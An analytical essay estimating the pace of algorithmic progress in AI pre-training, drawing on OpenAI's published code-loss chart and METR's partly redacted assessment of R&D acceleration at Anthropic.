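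The need for larger experiments is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers have to test a scale-dependent method at many scales to learn how useful it is. Byrnes thinks this is partly why the error in balancing model size and data lasted until 2022, because it mattered little in smaller runs and finding it took a series of very expensive ones.

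If Barnett's trend continues, the typical innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop in 2028, more than Chinchilla's entire training run. Suppose a laboratory always tests ideas at 1% of the compute of its largest run. If that run grows 3.5x a year, so does the compute each test needs. If the laboratory's compute budget grows at about the same pace, it can run about the same number of tests each year.

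### Whether better data count

Patel mainly argues that recent progress has come from more and better data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from a given amount of it. He treats reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program picks out the successful ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Companies also pay experts in many fields to write examples and explain their reasoning.

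His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's outputs through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy its developer's training tricks that way. He argues that catching up would take longer if the tricks caused most of the progress.

The argument is weaker for pre-training. Developers can learn methods from published papers, and Barnett found that 12 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek. A developer could therefore catch up quickly even if methods matter a lot. Sample efficiency also differs from compute efficiency. A mixture-of-experts model can train on the same number of tokens as an ordinary transformer using less compute.

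Anson Ho also suspects that data account for most of the gains, and in his newsletter for Epoch AI he credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Millidge points to the shift to processed and synthetic text, and to the large sums that companies selling training data now earn. One of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending shows that better data are valuable, but much of it goes to post-training. Ho has some doubt about the view because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

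People also disagree about which data improvements are algorithmic. Greenblatt would count better code for filtering web pages, but not examples that thousands of people are paid to write, because a company can keep buying more examples without any new idea. A commenter on Byrnes's essay would count synthetic data as algorithmic, since better algorithms produce it.

Byrnes's check on his own estimates suggests that data could matter a lot. Andrej Karpathy's recent model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600x saving could be made up of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from data. Over seven years, the learning algorithms alone would give about 1.3x a year, or 1.7x with data included. He chose the factors to fit the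 total, so they are only illustrative.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2026 | Learning algorithms since 2018 | About 1.3× |
| Byrnes's split for nanochat | Learning algorithms and data | About 1.7× |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Pre-training loss | Somewhat below 3× |
| Amodei, 2025 | Cost of training, apart from reasoning; perhaps includes hardware | About 4× |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | All algorithms, but not purchased data | 4.5× |
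| Ho, 2026 | Algorithms, data and post-training | About 10× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing models, including post-training | 16× to 60× |

Ho and colleagues' original estimate of 3x already includes the effect of better data, to the extent that the data help a model predict Wikipedia articles. It is therefore most fairly compared with Greenblatt's guess for pre-training loss, which was below 3x in 2025. The estimates clearly above 3x per operation all include post-training, so they don't show that better data have pushed the pre-training rate above 3x.

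## What OpenAI's published losses show

A base model's loss measures pre-training alone, because developers can calculate it before post-training begins. Laboratories usually keep their models' losses secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of losses for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted other developers to accept common limits on AI development based partly on loss. The chart is also the most direct public record of pre-training progress at a leading laboratory.

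The loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Working out how much of the fall came from better algorithms requires the irreducible loss, which nobody knows, and the models' training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

### The test and the scores

OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the sample is a fixed snapshot, so every model predicts the same text. Pachocki reported this loss because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its pre-training.

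In his text, he gives rounded losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that he doesn't name. The three-decimal values below come from a secondary account of his chart. They agree with the rounded figures, but that account is the only source for 0.871 and 0.732. For some other models, only comparisons are available. Zvi Mowshowitz read from the chart that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5. Microsoft ran the same test on a model of its own and placed the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol near 0.82.

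| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Similar to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Similar to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | From February 2026 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Around 0.82 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Next internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 |

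If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. All these losses are far below 1.69, Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the lowest possible loss on their own training text. Code is more repetitive than prose and follows stricter rules, so its minimum must be lower, and estimates made on other text don't apply to it.

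### How much faster the loss fell

Between March 2022 and February 2026 the loss fell by 0.115, or about 0.03 a year. It then fell by another 0.110 in just over nine months, up to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. That is about 0.14 a year, almost five times the earlier rate.

The slow rate averages two different periods. The loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.042 in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Codex. By this measure, pre-training in 2026 improved about ten times as fast as in 2023–2025, but only about twice as fast as in 2022. The comparison with 2022 depends on which release date is used for GPT-3.5. Most people first used it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Counting from then, the loss fell at a rate of about 0.25 a year before GPT-4, faster than in 2026.

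GPT-4.5 makes the acceleration look smaller still. It came out in February 2025, a year before GPT-5.3 Codex, and apparently had a lower loss. If OpenAI's newer base models of 2026 each did at least as well as the one before, GPT-5.5 scored somewhere between 0.87 and 0.82, and so did GPT-4.5. The slopes through GPT-4.5 depend heavily on where in that range it was:

| Assumed loss of GPT-4.5 | Yearly fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Yearly fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
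|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| 0.82 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The rate of progress roughly tripled in the first case, rose by about 60% in the middle one, and fell in the last. None of these is close to a fivefold acceleration. Leaving GPT-4.5 out is still reasonable for some purposes, since Mowshowitz attributes its low loss to its size and OpenAI went back to smaller models afterwards. The series without GPT-4.5 tracks the base models behind most of OpenAI's products, while the full series tracks the lowest loss the company had reached by each date.

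Release dates are also a poor guide to when pre-training improved, because OpenAI often builds several products on one base model. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI built the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company was still using that base in December 2025. Several points at the same loss can therefore come from a single training run, so the flat stretch on the chart is weak evidence of how much progress OpenAI's pre-training researchers made in those months.

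Their work reached the public later, all at once. Brockman described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, so some of the improvement that appeared in 2026 dates from 2024. Spreading the improvement over the years when the work was done gives a slower rate. If GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4 in May 2024, the loss fell by roughly 0.15 in the two and a half years to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.06 a year. That is slightly slower than the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

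The dates at the other end are also uncertain. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If that model shares its base with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had the base for some time before the November release, and the slope for 2026 would be steeper than 0.14 a year. Without the dates of the training runs, nobody outside the company can determine the pace to within a factor of two.

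### Converting loss into effective compute

A fall in loss is hard to interpret without a conversion into compute. In the scaling law L = E + B·C^(−α), the effective compute needed to go from a loss of L₁ to a lower loss of L₂ grows by this factor:

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

With an exponent α of 0.15, close to the value from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the power 1/α is about 6.7. If the floor E is 0.4, GPT-5.3 Codex's loss is 0.471 above it and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.361 above it. The ratio of these two gaps is 1.305, and raising it to the power of 6.7 gives about 6. The fall in loss from 0.871 to 0.761 is therefore equivalent to about 6x as much effective compute. With a floor of 0 the figure is only 2.5x, and with a floor of 0.6 it is 32x.

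The floor can't be much higher than 0.6. It must be below 0.732, the unreleased model's loss, and Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70. But even a slightly higher floor matters, since at 0.65 the same fall in loss would be worth about 100x. Pachocki likewise warns that progress will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

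The exponent is also a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI has a scaling law for this code. Comparing two falls in the same series avoids this problem, because the exponent affects both equally. On a logarithmic scale, the fall from 0.871 to 0.761 is 1.8 times as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the floor is 0, and 2.5 times as large if the floor is 0.6.

Turning that ratio into a factor requires knowing the size of the earlier step. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the previous one, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If GPT-3.5 was halfway between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 used about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5. Suppose that this tenfold increase accounts for all of GPT-4's lower loss.

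| Assumed floor | Value of the 2026 fall, with an exponent of 0.15 | Value if the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was worth 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5× | 57× |
| 0.4 | 6× | 100× |
| 0.6 | 32× | 300× |

The last column may be too high. OpenAI developed GPT-3.5 from a code-completion model, so it was probably unusually good at predicting code for its size. That would make the step to GPT-4 look small on this test, and later steps look large by comparison. Still, the table shows that an exponent taken from other data could be wrong enough to change the answer tenfold. The fall in loss in 2026 could correspond to anything from a few times to a few hundred times as much effective compute.

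### Dividing out the growth in training compute

The algorithmic gain is the growth factor for effective compute divided by the growth factor for training compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table below uses three invented growth rates for training compute and the conversions with an exponent of 0.15.

| Growth in training compute | Gain left if the floor is 0 | Gain left if it is 0.4 | Gain left if it is 0.6 |
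|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 3× | 16× |
| 5× | 0.5× | 1.2× | 6× |
| 20× | 0.1× | 0.3× | 1.6× |

A value below 1x would mean that OpenAI's methods had become less efficient, which is unlikely, so the assumed floor or exponent is probably wrong in those cases. At a steady rate of 3x a year, algorithms would improve by about 2.4x in the nine months between the two releases. A floor of 0.4 and a 2.5-fold increase in training compute would fit that rate exactly, with no acceleration. A floor of 0.6 and a doubling of compute would imply one of the fastest rates proposed.

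There are good reasons to think that training compute grew a lot. However, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier generations, and Epoch AI's researchers concluded that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, as Transformer reported. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, as Brockman's account implies, it needed no new pre-training run.

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, attributed the pause partly to a shortage of chips. He estimated that at the start of 2025 OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and test new ideas. Reasoning training offered comparable improvements for a small fraction of the cost.

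Both limits were temporary. OpenAI was opening large new data centres, and the cost of post-training had grown so much that bigger pre-training runs were becoming attractive again. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, though Josh You didn't expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If they were right about GPT-6, OpenAI caught up in 2026 after two years of using relatively small base models in its main products. In that case, the loss would have stayed flat and then dropped sharply even if algorithms had improved at a constant rate.

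Some people who follow the laboratories closely attribute more of the progress to algorithms. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote in a personal capacity that compute efficiency appears to be a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. However, the comment is about the field in general and includes no figures for OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 could provide a much better estimate. They reached similar losses, so one can compare their compute without assuming a floor or an exponent. The models came out a little over a year apart, so if algorithms improved 3x a year, GPT-5.5 would have needed between a quarter and a third of the compute used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the compute used for each model, provided the losses are close enough. With a floor of 0.6 and losses near 0.85, a difference of 0.01 between the losses would shift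 the result by about 30%.

### How OpenAI explains the fall

In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to the results of long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He adds that AI systems have already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. This is the best-informed explanation available, and it implies that AI agents did not cause most of the fall. But because it groups research with compute, it doesn't show how much of the fall came from better algorithms.

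OpenAI has published more about the part due to automation. It released *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September and a second report with the same main title on 18 November. The second report includes interviews with researchers about where the central ideas in recent models came from, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers said that people came up with every idea they considered central and that AI models only helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

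These accounts support Pachocki's attribution. People came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, so automated invention can't explain the progress up to that model, although faster coding and testing may have helped. The accounts come from a few interviews with employees, who may not remember exactly who thought of what.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that part of this increase may be due to changes in which tasks researchers give them. Some of the work remains difficult to automate. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

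OpenAI's activity figures don't by themselves establish faster scientific progress, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the increase coincided with greater availability of compute and wider use of Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

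In a survey described in the November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This suggests they value the agents roughly as much as a 1.4-fold increase in compute, since 1/0.7 is about 1.4. That benefit is substantial, but small compared with a fivefold change in the slope of the loss curve. The survey also measures stated preferences, which may differ from the agents' real effect on research.

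The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the agents are improving as fast as benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares OpenAI's data on real research tasks with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Between June and October, the length of task that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than in those forecasts. If he is right, automation is an even less likely explanation for the sudden fall in loss.

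The November report also gives a measure of output, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the capabilities index. On this version, OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI puts the trend on the original index at 14 points a year since September 2024. The two rates are not strictly comparable. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

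At face value, capabilities have grown about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend, while the loss has fallen almost five times as fast as before. The two are compatible, because post-training drove much of the earlier growth in capabilities, and in 2026 better base models may have contributed some of the growth that post-training used to. But the index alone shows little sign of a sudden change, so it doesn't independently confirm that pre-training algorithms have started improving faster.

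### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Several features of the test could distort the curve, though not all in the same direction.

A change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens could make its improvement look smaller than it is. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to one called o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it can fit the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.961 instead of 0.913. On the old scale, GPT-5.3 Codex would have a loss of 0.827 instead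 of 0.871, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be twice as large as the chart suggests.

If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the chart therefore understates the progress made between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerates the acceleration afterwards. But a change made in 2024 can't explain a fall during 2026, when the models presumably all used the same tokenizer. OpenAI could remove the doubt by reporting the loss per byte of text instead of per token. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that laboratories do this so they can compare their models.

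OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out code is small. Random error is probably not a serious problem, because every model predicts the same code, so unusually difficult passages raise all the losses and change the differences between models much less. But a small sample can still be unrepresentative. Pachocki writes that many research teams have worked hard to reduce perplexity. If OpenAI's researchers have spent years choosing the methods that do best on this particular code, some of those methods may suit it better than they suit code or text in general. The measured loss would then fall faster than the loss on a fresh sample.

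The age of the code could also matter. A snapshot from 2025 or 2026 would contain software libraries and coding habits that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Newer models would predict it better simply because their training data were more recent. If the snapshot includes code written by OpenAI's own agents, newer models may also be better at predicting its style. OpenAI has not said when it took the snapshot, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

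A growing share of code in the training data is a more serious problem for estimates of algorithmic progress. Coding agents have become an important product, which gives OpenAI a reason to train on more code. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if its architecture and training method are unchanged, and it may be no better at predicting anything else. In the extreme case where only code helps a model predict code, doubling the share of code would lower the loss on this test as much as doubling all the training data. That would be equivalent to increasing compute by up to about 2x, which is nearly as much as the whole drop in loss in 2026 if the floor is 0.

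Whether this counts as progress depends on the definition. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year also includes gains from better data, but extra code does little to help models predict the Wikipedia articles they used as a test. OpenAI's figures would be more comparable if the company also published losses on general text. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor proxy for the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and writes that evaluating them and modern models on general text would still be informative. The same test would show how far newer models have improved outside programming.

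Others object that loss is a poor measure of what models can do. Researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to the news site PYMNTS. Pachocki himself notes that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, though their losses were similar. GPT-4.5 had a low loss on OpenAI's code, yet You believes the company considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

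These are strong reasons not to treat loss as a complete measure of intelligence, but they matter less for measuring the rate of pre-training progress. There, it helps that loss leaves out the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning. Loss on a broader sample of text, together with the compute used for each base model, would give a much firmer estimate of that rate than any benchmark.

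## What outside investigators found at Anthropic

OpenAI published losses without the training compute needed to interpret them. At Anthropic, METR's researchers saw records of both pre-training efficiency and training compute, but the company removed from their public report most of the evidence they had found most useful. The main public result is an estimate based on benchmark scores that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so the estimate doesn't give a rate for pre-training, but it allows a rough calculation of how fast Anthropic's methods as a whole would have to be improving.

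### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

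According to METR's summary of the data, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared past figures for the efficiency of its algorithms and the strength of its models, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The investigators also saw figures for training compute, data efficiency and chip use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases. With figures like these, METR could presumably compare Anthropic's pre-training methods from one year to the next, which nobody can do from public data.

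METR's published key findings don't include such a comparison. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

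Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information was also commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep methods secret, but weaker reasons to withhold a single yearly figure for pre-training efficiency, from which competitors would learn much less.

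### How much faster the scores rose

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that the usual index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

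METR based its overall judgement on the hidden evidence as well as the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only tasks with clear instructions and a clear way to grade the result.

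METR was much firmer in ruling out one possible cause of the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. Compute may still account for a large part of Anthropic's progress, but its growth did not speed up in a way that would explain the acceleration.

### What this would require of algorithms

If compute is growing no faster than before, all of the acceleration must come from better methods, which would have to improve a great deal. Suppose that a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute, as in the *Rosetta Stone* equation. Suppose also that before October 2025, training compute was growing 4.5x a year and algorithms were improving 3x a year. Effective compute was then growing 13.5x a year (4.5 × 3).

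For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must too, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 13.5^1.9, or about 140x, a year. Training compute still grows 4.5x a year, so algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 140 / 4.5, or about 31x a year. If scores rise only 1.5 times as fast, the bottom of METR's interval, algorithms must improve about 11x a year.

These numbers are illustrative, since neither 4.5x nor 3x was measured at Anthropic. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier period. The table shows the result for three such rates, with compute growth held at 4.5x: 1.6x, which is typical of the controlled experiments; 3x, as above; and 10x, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithms, data and post-training together.

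| Rise in scores compared with before | Algorithms needed if they were improving 1.6× a year | If 3× a year | If 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.9× | 6.5× | 31× |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.3× | 11× | 67× |
| 1.9 times as fast | 9.5× | 31× | 310× |
| 2.8 times as fast | 56× | 325× | 9,500× |

The assumed growth in compute matters less. At 3.5x a year instead of 4.5x, the central result falls only from 31x to 25x.

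The largest values in the table are not believable as rates of algorithmic progress. A developer whose methods improved 9,500x in a year could match its best model of the previous year with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. Either the true acceleration is closer to the bottom of METR's range, or some of the gain in scores comes from changes that don't act like extra training compute.

Post-training is one such change, because "algorithms" here covers everything except training compute, as in the *Rosetta Stone* study. If pre-training methods kept improving at 3x a year, everything else would need to contribute only about 10x to reach 31x. Anthropic could also raise its scores by moving some of its compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, if that helps more on the benchmarks. This would count as better algorithms in the calculation, even though total compute and pre-training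 methods were the same. So the AECI could grow 1.9 times as fast even if pre-training methods were improving no faster than before.

To go from 3x a year to 31x, research would have to produce about 3.1 years' worth of the earlier algorithmic progress in one year, because 3^3.1 is about 31. If research only doubled in speed, scores would rise about 1.4 times as fast as before. Doubling the growth of capabilities is therefore much harder than doubling the speed of research when compute growth doesn't change.

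### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It calls this figure very uncertain and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, then without AI, scores would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before. In the 3x example, other causes would then have raised algorithmic progress to about 4.8x a year, and AI would have raised it from there to 31x.

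The investigators had not expected a large acceleration. They thought that research had diminishing returns and that progress depended on growth in compute, so speeding it up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Anthropic's use of AI could be that input. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do their work and does little research on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

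Anthropic's employees report much larger benefits. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

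The company's output of code is a more objective measure but no easier to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling. Even if he is right, the earlier calculation suggests that doubling the speed of research would not double the growth of capabilities.

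METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and saw no evidence that any of them would be significant. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding gives some reason to doubt that algorithmic progress is about to run out, but it doesn't show how fast pre-training methods are improving now.

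### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic first reported a clear break in its AECI trend in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The trend line, based on eight earlier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, not to help from AI. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was less capable and scored only about one point above the line, within normal error. At that stage, it would have been reasonable to conclude that Mythos Preview was an isolated success.

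Anthropic had also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that the gain was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything. In May, METR (2026) similarly thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

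In August, Anthropic's new Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

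METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

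Anthropic's later system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, also contain lower estimates than METR's. Mowshowitz reports these as at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9x is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae reports.

In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report.

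The threshold in Anthropic's policy requires that capabilities be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's results come close to meeting both conditions. But METR used Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If Anthropic had ever sustained a faster pace without much help from AI, the same results would fall further short of the threshold.

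On 5 November, McCandlish promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. A series of efficiency figures that separates pre-training from reinforcement learning would be the most useful thing it could include for measuring progress in pre-training.

### A late start with reasoning models

Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025. METR acknowledges that it could be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to reasons for the company's low early growth. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than its pace in that period, a speed-up of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5 times.

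*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that Anthropic may have started slowly because it moved to large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI. The ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Epoch AI also linked the earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models.

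This explanation covers both companies. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so a doubling can happen without them. The explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. METR nevertheless attributes most of the present acceleration to AI after seeing Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check how well those data rule out the alternative.

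Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. A one-time change in training should steepen the trend once and leave it straight afterwards, while increasingly capable AI assistants should keep steepening it. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the break in Anthropic's trend, though the data are sparse. METR has seen signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and warns that it may be underestimating the acceleration if it gives these signs too little weight. But neither explanation requires faster progress in pre-training, since AI assistants could be helping mainly with reinforcement learning.

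### Unreleased models and easily checked tasks

The case for a continuing acceleration depends partly on models that the public can't use. METR's data include three of these, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with little change in the pace otherwise, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out.

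dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found a pattern between the two. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the scores quite well. In the 3x example, that growth would require algorithms to improve about 15x a year, half the rate that METR's central estimate implies. The jump itself might partly reflect a move to a larger family of models.

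Counting each internal model separately may also overstate the evidence about pre-training. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date on the chart as a public model. dprkay infers from this that each pair shares a pre-trained model and differs only in later training. The scores within each pair are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. If so, those differences come from post-training, and counting both models in a pair as evidence of faster pre-training would count the same run twice.

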